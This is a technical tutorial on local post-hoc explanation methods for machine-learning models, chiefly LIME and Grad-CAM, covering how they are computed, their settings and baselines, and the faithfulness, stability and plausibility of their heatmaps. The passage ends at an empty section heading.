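# Local post-hoc explanations such as LIME and Grad-CAM: producing them, checking them and reviewing them in large numbers

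## What a local explanation is and when people use one

A local explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave one output for one input. It is usually a marked-up copy of the input, such as a photograph with some regions coloured in or a patient's record with a weight beside each entry. Researchers published the best-known local explanation methods between 2009 and 2017. LIME and Grad-CAM, two of the most widely used, both date from 2016.

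*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives an early example of a local explanation. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and it labelled a picture of a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball "pomeranian". To test whether the dog or something around it led to that label, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. For most positions the label stayed the same. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still in view the top label became "tennis ball". So the label depended on the face. The map of those drops, with one value for each position of the square, is the local explanation.

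### The terms

The classifier in that experiment is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording where in the image its pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to the maps from earlier layers. Zeiler and Fergus's network reduced an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 256 maps of only 6 by 6 cells, which is why heatmaps taken from the last layers look so coarse. A strong feature map does not by itself explain the label. In their photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to text on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel.

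The network's final layer outputs one number per class, the class score. The softmax function then converts the scores S into probabilities that add up to one: P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where the sum is over all classes k. Anyone explaining a prediction has to choose between explaining the score and explaining the probability, because a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the scores for that reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The gradient of a class score is how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

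Vision transformers, the other common design for image models, cut the image into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them using learned weights. They have no convolutional feature maps, so methods that rely on those maps need adapting.

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in a prediction, and a heatmap shows those numbers as colours over an image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a prediction can be divided among the features in infinitely many ways, because each feature adds an unknown and there is only one prediction to constrain them all. Every method therefore adds its own rules to choose a division.

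One such rule is the baseline, the replacement that stands for a feature being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using one by the way people assign blame, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. In the Pomeranian example, the baseline was the grey square. Other options include a black image, a blurred copy of the photograph and the average of the training data, and the choice affects the attributions. If a method multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, a black baseline gives a black cat's fur an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model relies on the fur.

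A global explanation, unlike a local one, describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Their local explanations showed that one relative has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones. They warned that a summary over the whole dataset can cancel out such opposite effects. Generalising from a single local explanation can also mislead, because a feature that decides one case may hardly matter in others.

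Finally, these methods are post-hoc, meaning that people apply them after training to models that were not designed to be interpretable. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, of whom 34 used post-hoc methods and 18 used readable models, including nine who used only readable models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat built-in interpretability as a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention, the internal weighting in many language models, which some researchers took for a ready-made explanation until others found reasons to doubt it.

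### The main methods, in order of appearance

In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient of the class probability to explain any classifier's predictions. Occlusion followed in November 2013. This method covers part of the input with a grey square, runs the model again and records the drop in the class score. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to image networks, giving each pixel its largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels. Occlusion requires a new run of the model for every position of the square, while the gradient map requires one backward pass.

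Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the model's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that fed into it, keeping the total constant. A pixel's share is positive if it is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it.

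*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps in December 2015. The method uses networks that average each final feature map into one number and then score a class as a weighted sum of those averages. Applying the same weights to the maps before averaging shows where in the image the score came from. Networks with different final layers had to be modified and retrained, which in most cases lowered classification performance by one or two percentage points.

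Two methods were built to avoid such restrictions. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) fits a simple surrogate model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*) uses gradients to get the weights for a class activation map without changing the network.

Integrated Gradients followed in March 2017 to fix a fault in plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the fault with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map attributes nothing to x, although x alone changed the output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here x = 0, to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. In this example the average is one half and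 the distance is 2, so the attribution to x is 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

Two months later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has far too many orders to try, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling and other approximations.

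Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function, such as one that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number, because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. Shapley values attribute half to each number, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

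### Four jobs

The most immediate use of a local explanation is to decide whether to trust one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can judge whether that evidence is sensible. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends LIME for such questions about a single patient but advises against it for anyone who needs a consistent account of the predictions overall.

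People also use explanations to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the collected data but not in the real task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

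Selvaraju and colleagues found a shortcut in a network trained to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to suspect that the network was relying on gender. They confirmed this by counting the men and women in the pictures and then retraining the network. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. Test accuracy rose from 82% to 90% after they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set.

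A third use is choosing between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second newsgroup classifier by removing many of the misleading words from the training data. Its accuracy was lower than the first classifier's on the original test set (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Someone going by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier, and the explanations gave a reason not to. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two image networks, VGG-16 and the weaker AlexNet, using only pictures that both had labelled correctly. From the visualisations alone, 54 crowd workers rated VGG-16 more reliable, by 1.27 on a scale from −2 to +2. However, the study compared only one pair of models, and their accuracy differed by about ten percentage points.

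The most demanding use is approving a whole model before a hospital or company deploys it. Approval covers every input the model will receive, including kinds that nobody has collected yet, whereas trusting a prediction concerns only one input. Ribeiro and colleagues said that explaining a single prediction is not enough for approval, and proposed showing people a chosen set of explanations. Looking for shortcuts falls between these two uses, because one heatmap can raise the suspicion of a shortcut, but finding out how often the model relies on it takes many inputs.

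It is doubtful how well the methods serve these purposes in practice. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who work on language models for tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching résumés to jobs. Eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME. Only four said their explanation methods met their goals.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

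An explanation can be good in several senses, which people often confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Stability is how little an explanation changes in response to changes that should not matter. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) applies the idea to neighbouring inputs, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) extends it to changes in the model and in the method's settings. LIME can explain the same photograph differently on a second run because it draws new random samples each time.

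The differences are easier to see with a classifier that has a known defect. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. This classifier labels a husky on snow "wolf", and we can imagine three different heatmaps for that image.

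Suppose one heatmap marks a patch of snow at the lower left on one run and a patch at the lower right on the next, and both patches push the output towards "wolf". The heatmap is faithful, but it is not stable, and it will look implausible to a viewer who expects the animal to be marked. A second heatmap marks the ears on one run and the muzzle on the next. It looks plausible both times, but the classifier used neither feature. A third marks the top left corner of every photograph on every run, so it is perfectly stable but worthless. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds a condition to rule out constant explanations like this one, because they would otherwise satisfy many formal requirements for stability.

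The faithful but unstable heatmap could plausibly occur in practice. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. Patches of snow that nearly always occur together are correlated features. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable, but only by leaving the correlated features tied.

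In real training runs, too, a model's explanations can become more plausible without its behaviour improving, and vice versa. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training objectives that include the model's explanations. The objectives that most improved the plausibility of the heatmaps were different from the one that most reduced reliance on a shortcut.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They worry that a judge might read a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation and mistake that explanation for the actual basis for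 the prediction. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to check. Researchers can check plausibility by asking people and stability by running the method again, but they can't observe a model's reasoning directly to compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they have to use proxies, each with its own assumptions. The proxies can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses. Because researchers can't see the model's reasoning, an odd heatmap may mean either that the model relies on something odd or that the explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg think that perfect faithfulness will probably never be found,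 since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method might count as faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

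## Producing and reading a LIME explanation

LIME hides random parts of an input many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output based on which parts were visible. The weights in that formula are the explanation. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on neural networks and random forests alike. The weights take a few lines of code to produce but are harder to interpret, because they describe the model's behaviour on heavily altered inputs and depend on settings that most users leave at their defaults.

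### From photograph to highlighted patches

In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves ran LIME on a photograph of a lion. Google's image classifier Inception V3 gave the label "lion" a probability of 0.36.

LIME first divides the photograph into patches called superpixels. The usual algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that lie close together, so the patches tend to follow edges. In Chaves's tests, photographs of 299 by 299 pixels had 66 superpixels on average.

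LIME then randomly keeps or covers each superpixel, with equal probability, and fills the covered ones with their own mean colour. Each photograph altered this way is called a sample, and LIME makes 1,000 by default. The model runs on every sample, and LIME records the probability of "lion". Running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per prediction for an Inception network in 2016. Chaves needed three minutes on a laptop and about one minute on a server.

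Samples that resemble the original photograph count for more in the fit. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write the default weight of a sample as

ψ(t) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

where t is the share of superpixels that are off. The expression 1 − √(1 − t) is the cosine distance between the sample and the original, with each written as a row of ones (on) and zeros (off). The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and its default is 0.25.

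LIME next fits the surrogate, a linear formula with one coefficient per superpixel plus an intercept. By default it uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. Finally, LIME outlines the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five.

For the lion, the largest coefficients were 0.075, 0.067 and 0.053, and the intercept was −0.153. The 0.075 means that the probability of "lion" was about 0.075 higher with that superpixel visible than with it painted over, while the other superpixels were shown or hidden at random. The intercept is the surrogate's output when every superpixel is painted over. A probability can't be negative, so the linear formula is wrong for that image.

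### The objective, and how software departs from it

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation of an input x as the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model's probability for one class, and G is a family of readable surrogates such as linear formulas or decision trees. L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f around x, with π_x as the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a charge for complexity. For linear surrogates they use the weighted squared error

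L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over the samples, z is the altered photograph and z′ is its row of ones and zeros. Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for anything longer. An exact solution would take too long to compute. They therefore chose K features with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and refitted those K by ordinary least squares.

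The surrogate explains one class at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a picture that an Inception network labelled "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They produced a separate explanation for each label with K = 10. The one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Because a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others, a patch showing the dog could get a negative weight for "electric guitar" just because it is evidence for "Labrador".

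Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, warn that an explanation method can lose some of its properties when it is implemented in software. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden superpixels in LIME, whereas the standard package fills them with the mean colour. According to the package documentation, the image version also keeps every superpixel in the fit (up to a limit of 100,000) and cuts the list to five only when it draws the picture.

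Other libraries also offer LIME, but with different settings. Xplique defaults to 150 samples, Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 45. VisuaLIME's sampling function makes 64 samples by default. DIANNA makes 5,000 and sets the image bandwidth to 25, which gives every sample a weight above 0.999, so a sample's closeness to the original image has almost no effect. Anyone who reports a LIME result should name the library and its settings.

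### Text and tables

Text needs no segmentation, because the features are simply the words. The three versions in the standard package compare as follows.

| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | a superpixel | a distinct word | a column's quartile or category |
| "Off" means | the patch's mean colour | every occurrence deleted | a different value, drawn using training data |
| Samples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
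| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Features in the surrogate | all | at most 10 | at most 10 |

Deleting every occurrence of a word at once gives the word a single weight regardless of position, which suits a model that only counts words. For a model that uses word order, the user can set the package to treat each position as a separate feature. The package then replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ".

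The tabular version differs more. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a young woman on the Titanic whose predicted chance of survival depended mainly on her sex and age. LIME can't remove a passenger's age, so it draws other ages using statistics from the training data. By default it divides numerical columns into quartiles and treats a feature as "on" when the drawn value falls in the same quartile as the passenger's own. A positive weight on age then means that being in her quartile raises the prediction compared with the other ages in the data. The weight doesn't show whether age differences within that quartile affect the prediction.

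By default, the LIME package centres its random draws for numerical columns on the mean of the training data rather than on the case being explained. If a patient has unusual values in many columns, few samples will resemble that patient. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so 16 columns give a width of 3.

### How local the explanation is

LIME switches each superpixel on or off with a fair coin flip, so a typical sample has half its superpixels off. Putting t = 0.5 into the weight formula gives a distance of 0.293 and a weight of 0.50, so a photograph with half its content painted over still counts half as much as the untouched one. These changes are larger than the "local" in LIME's name suggests.

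There are also no closer samples to outweigh it. With 66 superpixels, more than 95% of samples have between 25 and 41 of them off, which gives them weights between about 0.31 and 0.70. A sample with six or fewer off would get a weight of at least 0.98, but flipping a fair coin for each superpixel almost never produces one. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of superpixels to keep at random, so some of their samples were nearly intact.

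A narrower bandwidth doesn't solve the problem. At ν = 0.05, a half-hidden sample has a weight of about 0.00000003, and all the altered samples together weigh far less than the single untouched photograph. The regression then has almost no data to fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. A more local explanation requires a different sampling rule, such as hiding each superpixel with a probability of 0.1.

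The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. LIME's default image explanation is safest read as an average over half-erased versions of the photograph, and it may not describe what would happen if someone retouched one corner.

### What the weights settle down to

Different random samples give slightly different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that with enough samples the weights converge to fixed values, which depend only on the model, the photograph and the settings. Users can't work out from the proof how many samples are enough, because its bound contains a factor of e^(4/ν²), about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default bandwidth.

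The general formula for the limit is unwieldy, but it becomes short when the bandwidth is large and all samples count equally:

weight of superpixel j = 2 × (E[f given that j is on] − E[f])

E is the average over all coin flips. Since patch j is on in half the samples, the overall average E[f] lies midway between the average with j on and the average with j off. Twice the distance from this midpoint to either average is the whole gap between them, so the weight equals the average output with the patch visible minus the average output with it hidden.

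Two made-up models show what this average leaves out. Suppose that only two superpixels in a photograph affect the output, one on the left and one on the right. The first model outputs 1 only if both are visible, and the second outputs 1 if at least one is. Both models output 1 for the original photograph. The table gives each model's output, with the best linear surrogate's output in brackets.

| Left | Right | Both needed | Either suffices |
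|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 (0.75) | 1 (1.25) |
| on | off | 0 (0.25) | 1 (0.75) |
| off | on | 0 (0.25) | 1 (0.75) |
| off | off | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (0.25) |

When both superpixels are needed, the average output is 1/4 over the four rows and 1/2 over the two rows with the left superpixel on, so the weight is 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. When either superpixel suffices, the averages are 3/4 and 1, and the weight is 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.5. By symmetry, the right superpixel also gets 0.5 in both cases. LIME therefore produces the same picture for both models, although hiding only the left superpixel would reverse the first model's prediction and not change the second's.

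The default bandwidth barely helps to distinguish the two cases. In a photograph of 66 superpixels where only these two matter, each gets a weight of roughly 0.51 if both are needed and 0.49 if either suffices, a difference too small to see in a highlighted image.

Switching from LIME to SHAP would not distinguish the two models, because their Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are also the same. Two superpixels can be revealed in only two orders. If both are needed, the left one adds 0 when it is revealed first and 1 when it is revealed second. If either is enough, the reverse is true. The left superpixel's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.5 for both models.

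The surrogate's intercept does distinguish the two cases. It is −0.25 for "both needed" and +0.25 for "either suffices" (bottom row of the table). The package computes the intercept but doesn't show it in the explanation image. The lion's intercept of −0.153 is consistent with a model that needs several parts of the animal together, but with dozens of superpixels, other patterns could also produce a negative value. A more direct check is to hide each highlighted patch alone, then all of them together, and compare the model's outputs.

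The same arithmetic applies to larger groups. If the model outputs 1 only when all p superpixels in a group are on, and 0 otherwise, its average output is 1/2^p overall and 1/2^(p−1) when any one of them is on, so each gets a weight of 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on a handwritten digit with a detector that fires only when every pixel of a chosen shape is bright. They ran LIME five times for each way of dividing the shape among superpixels, and the weights matched the prediction. When the shape lay within one superpixel, that superpixel got a weight of 1, and when it spanned two, each got about 0.5, even if only a sliver crossed the border.

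When a prediction needs five superpixels to all be present, LIME gives each a weight of about 0.06, for a total of only 0.31. Shapley values give each 0.2, because they always add up to the whole change in output. LIME's weights are not shares of the prediction, and a superpixel can have a small weight even when the prediction depends on it.

Spreading a cue over several superpixels dilutes their weights in the same way. If any one of p superpixels is enough to produce the prediction, each again gets a weight of 1/2^(p−1). Suppose a model reacts to snow, as the husky and wolf classifier did, and any one of ten snowy superpixels is enough. Each would get a weight of about 0.002, which is easily lost among the random errors of 1,000 samples.

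### Choosing the superpixels

If the superpixels are too large, one highlighted patch contains both the animal and the ground under it, and the explanation can't show which of them mattered. If they are too small, the model's evidence is divided among many patches. A long list of small, nearly equal coefficients is a sign of this. VisuaLIME's documentation describes segmentation as key to a meaningful explanation.

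A practical test is to repeat the explanation with coarser and finer superpixels and check whether the same area still ranks highest. The weights themselves should change, because splitting a necessary patch in two gives each part half the original weight, even though the model is the same. Weights from two photographs therefore can't be safely compared unless the segmentations are similar.

Some variants replace quickshift with a segmentation that follows whole objects. Knab and colleagues describe one, DSEG-LIME, which uses the segmentation model Segment Anything and lets the user move between broad and fine segments. Their survey lists nearly 50 variants of LIME that change the segmentation, the sampling, the surrogate or the display. Half of the methods had no available code, and many papers compared their method only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell which is best.

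### Choosing what "off" looks like

The replacement for a hidden patch can spoil an explanation without any obvious sign. A patch that resembles its replacement gets a weight near zero, because hiding it barely changes the image. This happens to a black cat's fur when the baseline is black.

Chaves looked for such cases by inspecting 5,500 photographs by eye, then searching automatically for those closest to their own mean-colour versions, and found 12 clear failures. In one, a black tarantula on a beige background filled a single superpixel. The superpixel's mean colour was almost black, so "hiding" the spider left a spider-shaped silhouette. Inception V3 still had "tarantula" among its top five labels, and LIME did not highlight the animal. When Chaves filled the same superpixel with the average colour of its neighbours, the top five no longer included any spider label.

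Garreau and Mardaoui's result for linear models shows that mean-colour replacement can completely hide a superpixel's influence. If a model adds up pixel values ξ_u, each multiplied by a coefficient λ_u, LIME's weight for a superpixel is the sum of λ_u × (ξ_u − replacement value) over its pixels. Suppose the model gives every pixel in a superpixel of sky the same coefficient, in effect measuring its average blueness. The differences from the mean then add up to zero, so the superpixel gets zero weight, because replacing its pixels with their mean colour leaves the average unchanged.

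Chaves tried seven other fill colours and an inpainting network, which fills the gap with plausible content. The median colour of the neighbouring superpixels gave good explanations for 11 of the 12 failures. The exception was a sticking plaster. A patch of any flat colour still looks like a plaster, so only inpainting removed it.

Chaves also scored the methods by how far the probability fell after hiding the five top patches. For a camel, it fell from 0.61 to 0.15 with mean colour and to 0.01 with the neighbours' average. Each method hid the patches with its own replacement, so the scores partly reflect how well the replacement hides things, not only whether the method found the right patches. On 500 ordinary photographs, mean colour, neighbours' median and inpainting differed little, but inpainting took six minutes per image instead of one. Mean colour is therefore a reasonable default,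 as long as someone checks it by displaying the photograph with every superpixel off. If the object is still recognisable, the baseline needs changing.

Replacements can also fail by adding something the model reacts to. Chaves cites an experiment that filled rectangular patches with grey, in which about a fifth of the altered photographs got the label "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). A surrogate fitted to such outputs partly describes how the model reacts to grey patches.

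The effect can be more serious in medicine. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. LIME would then count those patches as evidence for "tumor", because hiding them changes the label.

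Sridhar and colleagues correct the problem by adding a small linear layer after the model's class scores and training it to give an altered scan the label that the model gave the intact one. This improved LIME's rankings on the brain scans, where the top-ranked patches alone were better at preserving the prediction. However, the explanation now describes the model and the added layer together, so it only partly explains the model that the hospital runs.

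### Choosing how much to show

The package outlines five superpixels however many the model used. For the tarantula, one would have been right, and the other four could only be distractions. For the lion, the coefficients fell gradually from 0.075 to 0.015 over the first seven superpixels, with no clear cutoff. Chaves's own implementation and the standard package agreed on the first six but differed on the seventh, so it makes sense to stop before the seventh.

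The outlined picture also hides the sizes of the weights. According to VisuaLIME's documentation, colour strength in the original package's image does not show a segment's weight. By default the picture also omits negative weights, so a viewer sees the evidence for "lion" but none against it. A bar chart of all the coefficients, positive and negative, takes one more line of code and shows how much they differ.

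In the text and tabular versions, the number of features requested affects the fit as well as the display. For up to six features, the package adds them one at a time, choosing those that most improve the surrogate. For more than six, it uses a quicker rule that fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest weights. Asking for seven words instead of six can therefore change which words appear among the first six.

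### Checking the surrogate's fit

A surrogate that approximates the model poorly can't explain it, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed telling the user how closely the two match. The standard package computes R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear formula accounts for. It also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which the user can compare with the model's output. In the two-superpixel example, those predictions were 0.75 and 1.25, and the model's output was 1.

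A low R² often means that the model relies on superpixels in combination. If a model needs p superpixels at once, the best linear surrogate reaches an R² of p/(2^p − 1), which is 1 for a single superpixel, 0.67 for two and 0.16 for five. Larger superpixels may help by putting the necessary parts back into one patch. Another option is a surrogate that can represent combinations, such as the regression trees in LIMEtree, one of the variants in Knab and colleagues' survey.

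A high R² is limited evidence that an explanation is good. According to the ELI5 documentation, the samples may have been too easy and uniform, or the neighbourhood too small to be informative. R² also can't distinguish a model that needs both of two features from one that needs only either of them, since it is 0.67 in both cases. Nor does it measure whether the baseline hides the object properly. If a tarantula still looks like a tarantula after it is hidden, a surrogate can fit the outputs closely and still fail to highlight the spider.

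### What superpixels cannot express

A list of present and absent superpixels can't explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

Mean-colour replacement makes this case worse, because the mean of a sepia patch is still sepia. If the model's output depends only on the tint, it stays the same in all 1,000 samples and every weight is zero. With grey replacement the output would change, but each patch would get a small weight, and the five displayed would be there because of their size or by chance. A viewer could easily mistake them for objects the model had recognised.

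The same difficulty applies to overall brightness, blur, camera noise and the number of objects in the scene. To test for such a cue, the user has to change the property itself and run the model again, for instance after converting the sepia photograph to neutral grey.

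## Producing and reading a Grad-CAM heatmap

Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from a convolutional network's feature maps, weighting each by how strongly it affects the score of a chosen class. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the network's internals, but it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The heatmap is a coarse grid enlarged to fit the photograph, so it looks more precise than it is. In some networks, an averaging step can also make the heatmap highlight areas that had no effect on the score.

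### From class score to heatmap

The user first chooses a class and a convolutional layer. The class is usually the one the network predicted, but any class will do. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects and its feature maps still record where those things are.

The network then runs on the photograph, and the software stores the feature maps A_1, A_2 and so on from the chosen layer. A backward pass computes the gradient of the class score S(c), before the softmax, for every cell of every map. Averaging the gradient over the Z cells of map k gives that map a single weight:

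α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S(c)/∂A_k(i, j)

Here i and j are the row and column of a cell. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values replaced by zero (the function called ReLU):

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative values, the error rate for locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

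Finally, the software enlarges L to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and lays it over the image as colour. For the network VGG-16, L has 14 by 14 cells, one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels in the photograph. The smooth outlines come from interpolation between cells and carry no information about the edges of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is why their maps failed to capture bicycles, which are very thin.

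### The relation to class activation maps

Grad-CAM generalises the class activation maps of 2015, which require a network that computes its class scores from the averages of its final feature maps:

S(c) = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A_k(i, j)

In such a network every cell of map k has the same gradient, w_k/Z, so averaging the gradient loses nothing and gives w_k/Z. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore the original weights divided by the constant Z, which disappears when the map is rescaled, so the two methods give the same picture. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet all have this structure.

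Other networks can treat the same activation differently depending on its position. VGG-16, for example, passes its final feature maps to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every cell. Grad-CAM still runs on these networks, but for each feature map it averages many different gradients into one number.

### What the average can hide

The problem appears even in a network with one feature map of four cells. Suppose the classifier adds up the top row and ignores the bottom row, so the gradient is 1 in the top cells and 0 in the bottom ones.

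| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The class score is 1, and all of it comes from the top left cell. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it. The heatmap is strongest in the bottom right cell, which the classifier does not use.

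The error can also make evidence against the class look like evidence for it. If the bottom right cell had a gradient of −1, it would lower the score by 3. The average weight would still be positive (0.25), so the cell would still be the hottest in the map, at 0.75.

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed. HiResCAM skips the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

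L = ReLU( Σ_k ∂S(c)/∂A_k ⊙ A_k )

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example, only the top left cell lights up.

If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, its class score is a constant plus a sum of terms, each a weight times an activation. HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer displays exactly those terms, grouped by position. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that the method highlights only cells that raised the score. The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or earlier layers of any network. On an ordinary ResNet, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original class activation map all produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer.

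Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on a ResNet-34 modified so that the two methods would produce different heatmaps. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, each pair for the same image and class. For "dog", 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM highlight. For "potted plant", 22% chose Grad-CAM and 68% HiResCAM. In one potted plant picture, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, although the network had also used other parts of the scene.

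Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%), even though only HiResCAM's maps matched the network's calculation. Good overlap with the object is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was correctly using the lungs.

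### A network blind to part of the photograph

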